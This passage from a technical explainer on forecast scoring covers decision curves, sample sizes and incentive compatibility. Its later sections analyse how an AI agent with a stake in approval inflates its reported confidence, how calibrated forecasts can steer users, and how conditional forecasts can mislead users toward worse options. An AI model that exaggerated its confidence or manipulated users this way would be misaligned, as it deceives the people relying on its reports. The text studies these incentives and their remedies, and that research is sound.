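Many published evaluations use neither. Flores and colleagues found plain accuracy in more than half of the papers on yes-or-no classifiers at two of the 2024 conferences they surveyed: ICML (55.8%), which covers machine learning in general, and FAccT (61.3%), which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a health conference, 78.8% reported AUC, the chance that a case where the event happens gets a higher forecast than one where it doesn't. Fewer than 15% of papers reported proper scores such as the Brier score, and at ICML fewer than 5% did.

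Accuracy is equivalent to decision loss at a threshold of 50%. Flores and colleagues point out that using it for criminal sentencing treats a wrongful imprisonment as no worse than a wrongful release. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that accuracy can also reward dishonest forecasts if users act at a different threshold. Suppose doctors treat every patient whose chance of cancer is above 10%. Treating a patient with a 30% chance counts as an error 70% of the time, so a model would score better on accuracy by reporting 5%. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated a model for ovarian tumors, every strictly proper score improved, but accuracy and most similar measures got worse.

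AUC and the number of true cases among the K highest forecasts both depend only on the order of the forecasts. These measures suit a hospital with a limited number of beds. If it has K beds to fill, finding one more true case removes one miss and one false alarm, so the number of true cases among the K highest forecasts determines the loss. But order isn't enough for a doctor who decides about each patient separately. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, note that dividing every forecast by ten leaves AUC unchanged, although a man with a 40% risk of prostate cancer would then hear that his risk was 4% and decline a biopsy.

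Flores and colleagues conclude that most papers use measures that don't fit their setting, because most real decisions are separate and have uncertain thresholds. Their evidence is weaker for this conclusion than for their counts. They checked only a few of the papers their language model classified by hand. A second model's reading suggested that the decisions were overwhelmingly separate, but the researchers left this result out of their summary because that judgment required more complex reasoning.

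### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers have used a form of decision loss since 2006, when Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin introduced decision curve analysis. It is based on net benefit, for which higher is better:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

Here n is the number of patients, TP the number correctly flagged, FP the number wrongly flagged and t the threshold.

Van Calster and colleagues apply it to ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Surgeons can use it to choose between advanced and conservative surgery. A common threshold is 10%, which means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each necessary one. Of 894 women, 434 had malignant tumors. ADNEX flagged 414 of them, along with 164 women whose tumors were benign, so its net benefit is

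414/894 − (164/894) × (0.1/0.9) = 0.463 − 0.020 = 0.443

Giving everyone advanced surgery would have a net benefit of 0.428, and giving it to no one would have a net benefit of zero. Compared with advanced surgery for everyone, the model avoids 296 needless operations but misses 20 malignant tumors, each counted as nine needless operations. The net saving is 116 operations, or 13 per 100 women.

Net benefit is decision loss on another scale. If a false alarm costs t and a miss costs 1 − t, as in the cost-loss problem, then

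net benefit = share of patients with the disease − decision loss/(1 − t)

Both measures therefore rank models the same way at any one threshold. A decision curve plots net benefit across the plausible thresholds for the model, for treating everyone and for treating nobody. For ADNEX, clinicians from several countries gave thresholds from 5% to 40%, and the model beat both alternatives throughout that range. *The continuous net benefit* (Benitez-Aurioles, Wynants and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to decisions with a continuum of options.

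A model can have a good net benefit even when its probabilities are wrong. There were 23% more malignant tumors than ADNEX predicted. Because its forecasts were too low, flagging women at a predicted risk of 6% instead of 10% would have reduced the loss by about 9%, with the penalty for each type of error unchanged.

### A range of thresholds

*The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* (Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers, 2017) makes the case against using the Brier score for medical decisions. Suppose cancer has spread to the lymph nodes in 20 of 100 patients, and missing it is 19 times as bad as removing healthy nodes, so the nodes should be removed when the probability of spread is above 5%. A sensitive test misses 1 patient and gives 40 false alarms. A specific test misses 10 and gives 4 false alarms. If we treat the results as forecasts of 0% or 100%, the Brier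 scores are 0.41 for the sensitive test and 0.14 for the specific one. But the decision losses are 0.030 and 0.097, so the sensitive test is much better for patients despite its much worse Brier score. Replacing each result with the probability of disease that it implies makes the Brier scores closer (0.139 and 0.117) but doesn't change their order.

Flores and colleagues reply that the trouble lies in the thresholds, not in averaging. They propose averaging decision loss over a plausible range from a to b. To compute this, we move any forecast below a up to a and any forecast above b down to b, and call the result x\*. Treating the outcome in the same way gives y\*. The average loss is then

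[(y − x\*)² − (y − y\*)²] / (2(b − a))

(Their theorem leaves out the 2, but their proof includes it, and it doesn't affect rankings.) For thresholds from 5% to 20%, a forecast of 30% for an event that doesn't happen has a loss of 0.125, which is these users' average loss from a false alarm. This score is proper but not strictly proper, because all forecasts above b get the same loss.

Over that range, the sensitive test has an average loss of 0.059 and the specific test 0.093, so the ranking now matches the decision. Flores and colleagues' reproduction of the full comparison is less convincing, because a model labelled "well calibrated" has a worse Brier score than one that underestimates risk. That shouldn't happen in a large sample when the models differ only in calibration.

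They also tested the range on a real disagreement about the risk threshold for prescribing tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer in women at high risk. Sources put the threshold at 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Only 1.3% of the Brier score's weight falls between 1.66% and 3%. The table compares a logistic model with two versions of XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. One version used an internal threshold of 2% during training.

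| Model | Brier score | Log score | Bounded Brier score, 1.66% to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.0263 | 0.156 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost | 0.0263 | 0.155 | 0.000662 |
| XGBoost with 2% threshold | 0.0415 | 0.193 | 0.000545 |

The modified model is the worst on both general scores, but its loss in the range that matters is 18% lower than that of the other two models. Those two tie in that range, perhaps because they give nearly every woman the same recommendation. Flores and colleagues report no margins of error for these figures, though they say the ranking stays the same under moderate changes to the range.

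They also object to averaging a decision curve across thresholds. Net benefit divides the loss by 1 − t, so the average gives a loss at a threshold of 40% about 58% more weight than an equal loss at 5%. That scale treats the net value of treating a sick patient as the same for everyone, but patients who agree about the value of survival may disagree about the burden of treatment. The objection doesn't affect comparisons at a single threshold.

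### Unknown, disputed and changing costs

Vickers and colleagues argue that a person who doesn't know the risk threshold for acting can't use a model. A 40% risk of cancer doesn't help a patient and doctor who can't tell whether 40% is high enough for a biopsy. This is true of the person deciding, but the evaluator may be someone else who doesn't know the threshold. A farmer can know what frost costs when the weather service doesn't. Shahroudi and colleagues add that developers of weather models can't foresee every use, and that running users' decision procedures to measure the loss can be slow and expensive.

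Disagreement about how bad each kind of error is gives a weaker reason to use a general score. The doctors who disagree about tamoxifen all choose thresholds of 3% or less, so their disagreement doesn't justify a score that puts nearly all its weight on higher thresholds.

Changes in a decision's loss matter less if the evaluator keeps the forecasts. Suppose a drug gives 1% of patients a side effect as bad as a heart attack. If it prevents a tenth of heart attacks, it is worth taking for patients whose heart attack risk is above 10%. If a new drug with the same side effect prevents a fifth, the threshold falls to 5%. An evaluator who stored each probability and outcome can recalculate the loss at the new threshold, but one who stored only yes-or-no recommendations can't.

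Decision loss matches users' actual losses only if they follow the forecasts and the assumed losses are right. Assel and colleagues acknowledge that net benefit assumes treatment's benefits and harms are about the same for all patients, apart from differences in their preferences. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) warn that a model with good discrimination or calibration after deployment can still harm patients, and recommend directly studying its effect on treatment and health.

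### How much data decision loss needs

Decision loss differs between two systems only on questions where their forecasts fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold. If that happens on 3% of 1,000 questions, only those 30 questions can show which system has the lower loss. With a threshold of 50%, one system would have to be right on at least 20 of the 30 for its lead to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level (one-sided). A system that is right on 60% of disagreements in the long run would reach significance only 29% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 150 disagreements, or about 5,000 questions.

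Medical studies can be much smaller. *ASLNet*, which presents a model for grading brain tumors, bases one of its decision curves on 37 patients, about five of whom were positive. Missing one more positive case would lower the net benefit by 0.027, nearly twice ADNEX's advantage over operating on everyone.

Vickers and colleagues reply that margins of error matter little for the choice. Someone who must choose between two buses home should take the one with the shorter average journey, even if the difference could be due to chance. That is good advice when both options are equally easy to adopt and the choice can't wait. But a hospital that would have to pay to replace its current system, or could collect another year of data, needs to know how uncertain the difference is.

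Even a strictly proper score can need a lot of data. The sample sizes that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated for Foresight Arena follow from the score gap on a single question. With forecast x, price q and outcome y, it is

(q − y)² − (x − y)² = q² − x² − 2y(q − x)

Only y is uncertain, so if the event has probability p, the variance of the gap is 4p(1 − p)(x − q)². An 80% chance of detecting an average gap of α, at the 5% level, then requires about

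n = 6.18 × 4p(1 − p)(x − q)²/α²

independent questions. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov set p to one half and assume that forecasts differ from prices by 15 points, which gives the middle column of the table.

| Average gap to detect | Forecasts needed, 15 points from the price | Forecasts needed if the forecasts are true |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 348 | 310 |
| 0.01 | 1,392 | 620 |
| 0.005 | 5,567 | 1,240 |

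The middle column may overstate the number of questions needed to detect small gaps. A forecaster who is 15 points from the price and exactly right has an expected gap of 0.15², or 0.0225. If the gap is only 0.005, about two fifths of that 15-point difference must be the forecaster's error. The last column gives the number needed if the forecasts are exactly right and the price is wrong by just enough to produce the gap. Even then, small advantages take hundreds of questions to detect. In Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's simulation, three artificial agents with better information than the market beat it by 0.003 to 0.005 after about 350 forecasts each, and none of these leads was clearly more than chance.

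The same method shows how much more data decision loss requires. Suppose one system always reports the true probability, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Another system is always five points off, equally often too high and too low. An 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about:

- 1,650 questions with the Brier score
- 11,000 with the average loss over thresholds from 40% to 60%
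- 49,000 with the decision loss at a threshold of 50%

This disadvantage shrinks if obtaining outcomes is the main expense, as when experts have to check an AI judge's verdicts. The evaluator can run both systems on all 49,000 cases but pay experts to check only the 5% where the systems' outputs fall on opposite sides of the threshold. That is about 2,500 checks, not far above the 1,650 that the Brier score needs.

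The Brier score's efficiency is useful here because the worse system is equally wrong everywhere, so both scores rank the systems the same way. In the breast cancer comparison, the two scores rank the models differently, and more data would only make it clearer that the wrong model has the better Brier score.

### Choosing a score

An evaluator should use decision loss when the forecasts feed one known decision, the cost of each error is known, users will follow the forecasts, and there are enough cases where the systems lead to different actions. A hospital choosing a model for one type of surgery may meet these conditions. If it has too few such cases, it can reasonably use a proper score weighted toward the decision threshold while it collects more.

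When experts can agree only on a range of thresholds, the evaluator should fix that range before seeing the results, average the loss over it and plot the loss at each threshold. If one system has a lower loss at every threshold in the range, the experts don't need to settle their disagreement. If the curves cross, the system with the lower average loss may still be worse for some users, so the evaluator should report where the curves cross.

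A benchmark whose users are unknown should rely on a strictly proper score, and a calibration check can limit how much users lose by trusting the forecasts. The benchmark should also publish every forecast and outcome so that users who know their own loss functions can calculate their losses.

There is a good case for reporting both kinds of measure even when the decision is known. Van Calster and colleagues recommend that studies of medical AI report AUC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and the spread of forecasts for patients with and without the disease. *The Lancet Digital Health* published a version of this guidance as *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025). For ADNEX, net benefit shows that the model is worth using, while the calibration plot shows that its probabilities are too low, so correcting them could help.

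General scores are also useful earlier, when developers are choosing between versions of a model. Van Calster and colleagues consider them more useful for such comparisons than for judging a single model, and Assel and colleagues have used the Brier score this way themselves. If a general score and decision loss favor different systems, decision loss should normally determine which one to deploy, provided the difference is larger than chance would explain. The evaluator should announce that rule before the test, since otherwise a developer can advertise whichever score looks better.

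## What happens to honesty when the forecaster gains from the decision?

A proper scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy for a forecaster whose only incentive is its score. Many forecasters also have a stake in the decision, meaning that they gain or lose from it apart from their score. For example, an AI agent that states its confidence before acting may earn more reward when the user lets it act.

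Suppose a coding agent reports the probability that its change to a program will work, and the user approves the change if the report is at least 90%. The agent's loss is its Brier score, minus 0.04 if the user approves. If its true confidence is 80%, an honest report has an expected Brier score of 0.16 and the user refuses the change. A report of 90% raises the expected Brier score to 0.17 but gets the change approved, so exaggerating lowers the agent's expected loss from 0.16 to 0.13.

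### When exaggeration pays

Let p be the agent's true confidence, x its report, t the approval threshold and g the gain from approval. The expected total loss is

(x − p)² + p(1 − p) − g if x ≥ t, and

(x − p)² + p(1 − p) otherwise.

An agent with p ≥ t wins approval by being honest. If p is below t, the cheapest report that wins approval is t itself, which adds (t − p)² to the expected Brier score. Exaggeration therefore pays when

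(t − p)² < g, or t − p < √g

With t = 0.9 and g = 0.04, the agent claims exactly 90% whenever its true confidence is between 70% and 90%, and reports its true confidence outside that range. For other proper scoring rules, the agent compares g with the Bregman divergence between p and t instead of with (t − p)².

Because of the square root, even a small stake can distort many reports. A gain of 0.01 leads to exaggeration over a range of 10 points. Giving the Brier score more weight narrows this range only slowly. To shrink it from 20 points to one, the developer would have to multiply the Brier score by 400.

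The pattern changes if approval becomes gradually more likely as the report rises. Suppose the user approves with a probability equal to the report. The expected total loss is then (x − p)² + p(1 − p) − gx, which is lowest at

x = p + g/2

The agent adds two percentage points to every report, up to 100%. If the chance of approval rises b times as fast as the report, the agent inflates its report by gb/2. Under the log score, it inflates the report by about gb·p(1 − p), which is largest when the agent is most uncertain.

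If a forecaster also receives a smooth gain h(x) that depends only on its report x, honest reporting no longer minimizes its total loss, unless h is constant. Under a smooth proper score, a small change from the honest report has almost no effect on the expected score, so the forecaster can lower its total loss by moving the report slightly in whichever direction increases h.

A gain that also depends on the outcome can be harmless. Suppose the agent gains 0.04 if an approved change works and loses 0.36 if it fails. If the change works with probability p, the agent's expected gain from approval is 0.04p − 0.36(1 − p), or 0.4(p − 0.9), which is positive only when p is above 90%. Approval then benefits the agent in the same cases as it benefits the user. The stake is a decision loss with a threshold of 90%, so adding it to the Brier score gives another strictly proper score.

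### Raising the threshold

A user who knows the stake can allow for exaggeration. If the user wants to approve changes with a true probability of at least 70%, a threshold of 90% selects exactly those changes, because every agent with a confidence of 70% or more will claim at least 90%. The decisions are right even though many of the reports are false. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves that the user should set the threshold √g above the lowest true probability worth approving, and that no approval rule linear in the report does as well.

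This works only while the adjusted threshold is at most 100%. With a gain of 0.04, an agent that is 80% confident is willing to claim certainty, so a user can't screen out everything below 90% this way. The user must also know the gain, and it must be the same for every task. If some approvals are worth more to the agent than others, a user with a single threshold may approve a weak change with a large gain and reject a better one with a small gain.

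### Helpfulness, calibration and autonomy

Lovén and colleagues' main theorem says that an agent can't always be as helpful, calibrated and autonomous as possible. They call an agent helpful if it chooses the most valuable action, calibrated if it reports that action's true chance of success, and autonomous if the user always approves. Suppose the most valuable change has an 80% chance of working and the threshold is 90%. The agent has three options:

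- It can propose that change and honestly report 80%, and the user refuses.
- It can propose the same change and claim 90%, and the user approves.
- It can propose a less valuable change with a 95% chance of working and report that honestly, and the user approves.

Each option gives up one of the three properties. The theorem assumes that the agent knows its chance of success, that approval depends on the report, and that for some tasks the most valuable action falls below the threshold. The third option also requires a safer action.

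The impossibility follows almost directly from these definitions. If some of the best actions fall below the threshold, honest reports about them lead to refusals, whether or not the agent has a stake. The stake affects only which property the agent gives up. It is also unclear why a user would want full autonomy, since the threshold exists to stop changes that are too likely to fail. The formulas for how much an agent exaggerates are more useful in practice.

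The theorem also depends on an unusually strict definition of calibration. Suppose half of an agent's changes have an 85% chance of working and half have a 97% chance. If the agent reports 91% every time, its reports match the observed frequency and the user approves everything, so the agent is helpful, autonomous and calibrated in the usual sense. Lovén and colleagues exclude this case by requiring every report to equal the true probability for that task, because a constant report doesn't help the user decide which changes to approve.

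### Can training produce the same exaggeration?

A stake in the decision can distort an agent's reports even if the agent doesn't plan to deceive. Suppose its reports vary during training in a bell curve around its true confidence of 80%. The Brier penalty is the same for reports equally far above and below 80%, but only the high ones can win approval, so training raises the average report. Lovén and colleagues prove this for the Brier score and a class of symmetric distributions that includes the normal. For skewed distributions, training can leave the average unchanged or lower it. Training that tries only reports close to 80% would also miss the gain from claiming 90%.

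Their experiment tested a simpler process. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model, 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and programming. They generated up to 32 answers for each task and measured the model's confidence in an answer by the average probability it gave to each successive piece of text. A program then picked the answer with the lowest total loss, which was the Brier score of that confidence minus a bonus if the confidence reached a threshold. They ran 540 configurations, combining six limits on the number of answers, six bonus sizes, three thresholds and five random seeds.

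In the table, hard tasks are those where the model's true success rate was below the threshold. Cohen's d is a difference divided by its standard deviation, and values above 0.8 usually count as large.

| Prediction | Result | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Without a bonus, picking from 32 answers improves the Brier score | 50% lower than with one answer | d = 1.31 |
| The largest bonus makes the Brier score worse | 41% higher than with no bonus | d = 1.10 |
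| Confidence on hard tasks clusters just above the threshold | 66% of picks, against 19% without selection | 47 points |
| A larger bonus increases inflation | Inflation rises, then levels off | Rank correlation 0.89 |
| Inflation is greater on hard tasks | 59 times as large as on other tasks | d = 5.35 |

The fifth result is the largest, but it is weak evidence of the stake's effect. When Lovén and colleagues picked answers at random, the same comparison gave an even larger d of 6.47, because the model was already overconfident on hard tasks. The other effects disappeared under random selection, which is better evidence that the bonus caused them. All five results also held for two other small models, Gemma 2 9B and Yi 9B. The researchers revised two of the five tests after settling on the original versions, but archived both the originals and the revisions.

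The experiment does not show that a model would learn to exaggerate, because the model received no training. The bonus was part of the program that picked the answers, which also had access to the answer key. The researchers first asked the model to state its confidence, but 93% of the selected answers had a stated confidence of 100%, so they used the probabilities instead. Even with the largest bonus, the selected answers had a better Brier score than single answers (about 0.39 against 0.55), so the bonus cancelled only part of the improvement from selection.

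### A prize for first place

A contest can give forecasters a stake even if nobody acts on the forecasts. Suppose ten forecasters all believe that an event has a 70% chance, and the one with the best Brier score wins a prize. If all ten report 70%, they tie, and a random draw gives each a 10% chance of winning. A forecaster who reports 71% instead wins outright whenever the event happens, which raises their chance of winning to 70%. If the others also move to 71%, a forecaster can gain the same advantage by reporting 72%.

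Although the Brier score is proper, forecasters gain by standing out when the prize depends on rank. Lovén and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Witkowski and colleagues, which found that a winner-take-all prize drives forecasts toward extremes. A developer who cares only about coming first on a leaderboard has a similar reason to submit overly extreme forecasts.

### Paying the forecaster for what the decision costs it

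If the user knows the stake, a payment can cancel it. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, describes all the payments that make honesty optimal. Let b(a, y) be the forecaster's gain when the user takes action a and the outcome is y, and let aₓ be the action the user takes after the report x. The user charges the forecaster

C(x, y) = S(x, y) + b(aₓ, y)

where S is any proper scoring rule. The forecaster pays C and gains b, so its total loss is S(x, y), and honesty is optimal. Conversely, if honesty is optimal under some charge C, then C − b must be a proper scoring rule, so every charge that works has this form.

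For the coding agent, b is 0.04 after approval and zero after refusal. The user can either add 0.04 to the agent's loss after approval or subtract 0.04 from it after refusal, since the two schemes differ only by a constant. Under the second scheme, an agent that is 80% confident has an expected total loss of 0.12 if it reports honestly and 0.13 if it claims 90%.

The user has to pay the agent 0.04 for refusal, so that approval and refusal are worth the same to it. If the user pays only 0.03, approval is still worth 0.01 more, and the agent exaggerates when its true confidence is between 80% and 90%. If the user pays 0.05, refusal is worth 0.01 more, and an agent with a true confidence between 90% and 100% does better by reporting just under 90%.

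If the forecaster's stake in the decision depends on the outcome, the payment that offsets it must too. In Boutilier's 2012 version, a division head forecasts demand for a new product, and gains influence if the company develops it and it succeeds but loses influence if it fails. Suppose the gain and the loss are each worth 0.10, and the company develops the product if the forecast chance of success is at least 70%. The division head wants development whenever the chance is above 50%. Under the Brier score alone, the division head benefits from exaggerating to 70% if the true chance is between about 58% and 70%. To remove this incentive, the company can charge the division head 0.10 if the product succeeds and pay 0.10 if it fails.

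An expert who can decline to forecast may also need a fee. The coding agent's expected Brier score is highest, at 0.25, when its confidence is 50%. If the user pays it 0.04 for withholding approval, a fee of 0.21 ensures that an honest agent never expects to pay the user on balance. A fee of 0.25 also ensures that it can't gain by staying silent and hoping for approval. Boutilier therefore recommends asking experts whose interests are small or close to the user's, or who have no choice about taking part. The cost also grows with the number of forecasters, because the user generally has to compensate each one.

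All of this assumes the user can also score refused changes, for instance by running them in a test environment. If a refusal hides the outcome, the score depends on the decision, which causes further problems.

### When the stake is only roughly known

Boutilier also shows that if the user knows each of the forecaster's possible gains to within δ and bases the payments on estimates inside those ranges, a misreport improves the forecaster's total by at most 2δ. The limit falls to δ if the user always picks the same point in each range, such as the lower end.

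Under the Brier score, a report that is off by e worsens the forecaster's expected score by e², so these limits also cap the misreport at √(2δ), or √δ with the more careful estimates. If δ is 0.01, the two caps are about 14 and 10 percentage points. The agent that receives 0.03 instead of 0.04 reaches the second cap when it raises its report from 80% to 90%.

A misreport affects the user's loss only if it changes the decision. Suppose a user loses 0.9 by approving a change that fails and 0.1 by refusing one that would have worked. This user does best to approve only changes with at least a 90% chance of working. If a misreport leads the user to approve a change with an 80% chance, the expected loss rises by 0.10, but if the chance is 89%, it rises by only 0.01.

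Boutilier therefore suggests making the penalty for misreporting steepest near the thresholds. One way is to add the user's decision loss to the Brier score. If the agent's confidence is p, exaggerating to 90% then raises its expected penalty by (0.9 − p)² + (0.9 − p). Without a payment for refusal, the agent still gains 0.04 from approval, so it exaggerates only when its confidence is above about 86%, instead of 70%. Getting the same result from the Brier score alone would require multiplying it by 27.

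Hiding the threshold is less effective. Suppose the agent thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 80% and 100%. Its chance of approval then rises five times as fast as its report over that range, so the formula gb/2 gives an inflation of 10 points. An agent whose true confidence is between 75% and 90% adds 10 points to its report, and one with a higher confidence claims 100%. Secrecy stops agents with a confidence between 70% and 75% from exaggerating, but it makes those above 90% exaggerate when they would have been honest if they knew the threshold. With a compensation rule, the user can safely keep the threshold secret, because the user only has to promise to cancel the agent's gain from whatever decision follows.

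Asking the forecaster about its stake doesn't generally solve the problem. Boutilier mentions preliminary results with Tuomas Sandholm suggesting that a user who always takes the best action can't generally get honest reports of both the forecast and the stake.

### Commitment and a separate reporter

Lovén and colleagues propose two repairs that don't require payments. One is commitment, in which the user and the agent settle in advance which tasks the agent will handle and which it will hand over to a person or a stronger system. The agent reports honestly throughout. If it hands over every task where its best action falls below the threshold, the work still gets done and the agent gives up only some autonomy.

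However, the proof assumes that the agent keeps to the agreement and that whoever takes over does the job as well as possible. The agent still gains by claiming 90% when it is 80% confident. Someone has to enforce the agreement, which is difficult because detecting small exaggerations takes a lot of data.

The other fix is to have one system act and another report. A critic estimates the chance that the coding agent's change will work, and the developer trains it on the Brier score alone. Because the critic gains nothing from approval, it gets its best expected score by reporting its actual estimate. The user refuses changes below the threshold, and unless someone else takes them on, any value they had is lost.

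The critic must know as much about the change as the agent does, and its errors can matter more than their effect on its score. Suppose true confidences are spread evenly between 0% and 100% and the critic is always five points off, equally often too high and too low. Its expected Brier score is only 0.0025 worse than a perfect critic's, but it puts 5% of all changes on the wrong side of the threshold. In half of these cases, the user approves a change they should have refused. Lovén and colleagues prove more generally that when the critic's errors are small, halving them cuts the added Brier score to a quarter but only halves the share of wrong approvals.

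Separation also fails if the forecaster regains a stake in the decision some other way. For example, a developer who tries several critics and keeps the one whose agent completes the most work still rewards high reports, even though no critic was trained to win approval.

### Steering users with calibrated forecasts

A developer who profits from approvals may not need false reports. When the agent reports 91% for changes with an 85% or a 97% chance of working, it is calibrated, but the user approves changes they would have refused with a more detailed forecast. Economists study this kind of influence using Bayesian persuasion, a model that Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In the model, a sender chooses how much detail to reveal, and a receiver who understands that choice takes the best action given what the sender reveals.

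In *Persuasive Calibration*, Feng and Tang (2025) study a forecaster that knows the true probabilities and wants to influence a user who acts as if its forecasts were true. The forecaster must keep its calibration error below a fixed limit. Suppose half of the changes are weak, with a 70% chance of working, and half are strong, with a 95% chance. Reporting the average of 82.5% every time would win no approvals. Among calibrated policies, the developer does best by reporting 90% for all the strong changes and a quarter of the weak ones, which together work exactly 90% of the time. It reports the true 70% for the other weak changes.

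The table shows how the result changes with the calibration error the forecaster may have. The losses are for the user who loses 0.9 from a failed change and 0.1 from refusing a good one.

| Forecasts | Weak changes reported as 90% | Changes approved | User's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full detail | 0% | 50% | 0.0575 |
| Persuasive, no calibration error | 25% | 62.5% | 0.0825 |
| Persuasive, error up to 0.01 | 35% | 67.5% | 0.0925 |
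| Persuasive, error up to 0.075 | 100% | 100% | 0.1575 |

A user who ignored the forecasts and refused everything would also lose 0.0825 on average. The perfectly calibrated forecasts therefore don't reduce this user's loss, although fully detailed forecasts would have cut it by 0.025. The user has no swap regret, as with any calibrated forecasts, but the developer gets all the benefit.

Feng and Tang prove that a forecaster with some room for error gains most by being overconfident at the top of its range, underconfident at the bottom and calibrated in between, although either of the miscalibrated parts may be empty. In the third row of the table, events forecast at 90% happen only 88.5% of the time, while those forecast at 70% happen 70% of the time. The theorem applies when calibration error is measured by the average gap and the forecaster's gain depends only on the user's action. Feng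 and Tang suggest that it may explain why neural networks are often miscalibrated at the extremes, but ordinary training losses also depend on the outcome, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to them.

A stricter limit on calibration error doesn't always help the user. Feng and Tang construct a case where the user does better if the forecaster is allowed to be slightly miscalibrated than if it must be perfectly calibrated.

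Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025) show in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* that a forecaster can learn to persuade from past data without knowing the true probabilities. The forecaster has to be decision calibrated for its users, but not fully calibrated. The method chooses from a finite collection of models or random mixtures of them. Given enough data, its result comes within any chosen margin of the forecaster's best result from that collection, and its calibration error exceeds the allowed level by no more than the same margin. The amount of data required doesn't depend on how many different cases can arise, but halving the margin takes about 16 times as much data.

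Tang and colleagues also prove that, for a single user, perfectly calibrated forecasts can reveal information in exactly the same ways as a sender can in Bayesian persuasion. Their forecaster does almost as well as a sender who knows all the probabilities and chooses from the same collection of models. The forecaster's purpose need not be selfish. In their examples, a government issues crop forecasts that encourage farmers to grow a wider variety of food, and a utility forecasts strain on the power grid to encourage people to save electricity.

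Measuring accuracy as well as calibration can reveal that a forecaster is withholding detail. In the example with weak and strong changes, the perfectly calibrated persuasive policy raises the average Brier score from 0.129 to 0.135. An agent whose loss includes the Brier score would choose that policy over reporting in full detail only if it gained more than 0.05 from each extra approval. The coding agent gains only 0.04, so it would report in full detail. A developer who gains more than 0.05 from each approval, or who is judged only on calibration, would still choose the persuasive policy.

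## Can forecasts about several options be scored when only one is taken?

When a user chooses one option over another, nobody learns how the rejected option would have turned out. A forecaster can exploit this even if it gains nothing from the decision apart from its score.

Suppose a user has two possible repairs for a failing program and time to try only one. A forecaster makes a conditional forecast, which covers what would happen under each possible action, in this case each repair's chance of working. The forecaster knows that the true chances are 60% for repair A and 10% for repair B, and the user tries whichever repair has the higher forecast. If the forecaster reports the true chances, the user tries A, and the expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the user tries B, and the expected score is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The forecaster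 therefore gets a better score by steering the user to a repair that fails 90% of the time, because that repair's outcome is easier to predict.

The forecaster is not penalized for the false forecast for A, since the user never tries A. A calibration check wouldn't expose it either, because only the 10% forecasts for B can be checked, and those repairs do work 10% of the time.

Markets have the same weakness. In 1999 Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, which run a prediction market for each option and cancel all bets on the options not taken. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever has the higher market probability of being profitable. That probability is 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but believes that solar's chance is only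 1/3. If the trader corrects only the solar forecast, the company chooses wind and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, the worse investment, and the trader profits from correcting the solar forecast.

### The impossibility result

In 2010 Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved that when a user always takes the option with the best forecast, every symmetric scoring rule lets some forecasters do better by steering the user away from the best option or by misreporting its chances. A rule is symmetric if relabeling the outcomes doesn't change the score, as with the Brier and log scores.

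For yes-or-no outcomes, a symmetric scoring rule gives an honest forecaster the same expected loss at 10% as at 90%. That loss is concave in the probability, so it is highest at 50%, and the forecaster would rather the user take an option with a 10% chance of success than one with a 50% chance.

The result assumes a single forecaster, a symmetric score and a user who never takes an option that looks worse. Researchers have found ways around it by dropping each of these assumptions.

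### Taking every option some of the time

Chen and colleagues drop the assumption about the user. The user takes every option with some positive probability and divides the forecaster's score by the probability of the option taken. If the user takes A with probability r and B with probability 1 − r, the expected loss is

r × S_A/r + (1 − r) × S_B/(1 − r) = S_A + S_B

where S_A and S_B are the expected scores of the two forecasts. The probabilities cancel, so the forecaster can't gain by changing them. It expects the same loss as if the user tried both repairs and scored both forecasts.

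Suppose the user tries the repair with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. An honest forecaster has an expected loss of 0.24 + 0.09 = 0.33. Reporting 5% for A raises A's part to 0.54 and the total to 0.63. With the same random choice but no weights, the false report would have a lower expected loss than the honest one, 0.135 compared with 0.225.

Chen and colleagues compare this user to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will still prepare equally for every question if any question might be graded and the assistant divides the graded question's score by the chance of picking that question. Chen and colleagues also prove that a decision market can't reward honesty about every option unless each option has some chance of being taken. There are exceptions with a single forecaster, but they are too rare to be useful.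 The user can still see the forecasts before setting the probability of taking each option.

Keeping forecasts honest this way means the user sometimes makes a worse choice. Trying B 10% of the time lowers the success rate from 60% to 55%. Trying B less often makes this drop smaller but the scores much noisier, as the table shows for an honest forecaster.

| Chance of trying the lower-rated repair | Success rate | Expected loss | Standard deviation | Largest possible loss |
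|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 0.33 | 0.40 | 1.6 |
| 10% | 55% | 0.33 | 0.79 | 8.1 |
| 1% | 59.5% | 0.33 | 2.6 | 81 |
| 0.1% | 59.95% | 0.33 | 8.1 | 810 |

The largest loss occurs when the user tries B and it works. A user who has a 1% chance of trying the lower-rated repair on each decision has about a 60% chance of never trying it in 50 decisions. In such a run, the forecaster that understates A will usually have the better average score. A developer who trains a model on these scores would therefore need a lot of data before honest forecasts reliably scored better.

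Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, show that letting forecasters trade contracts can limit their losses to what they paid. But the market's organizer then faces losses with no limit known in advance.

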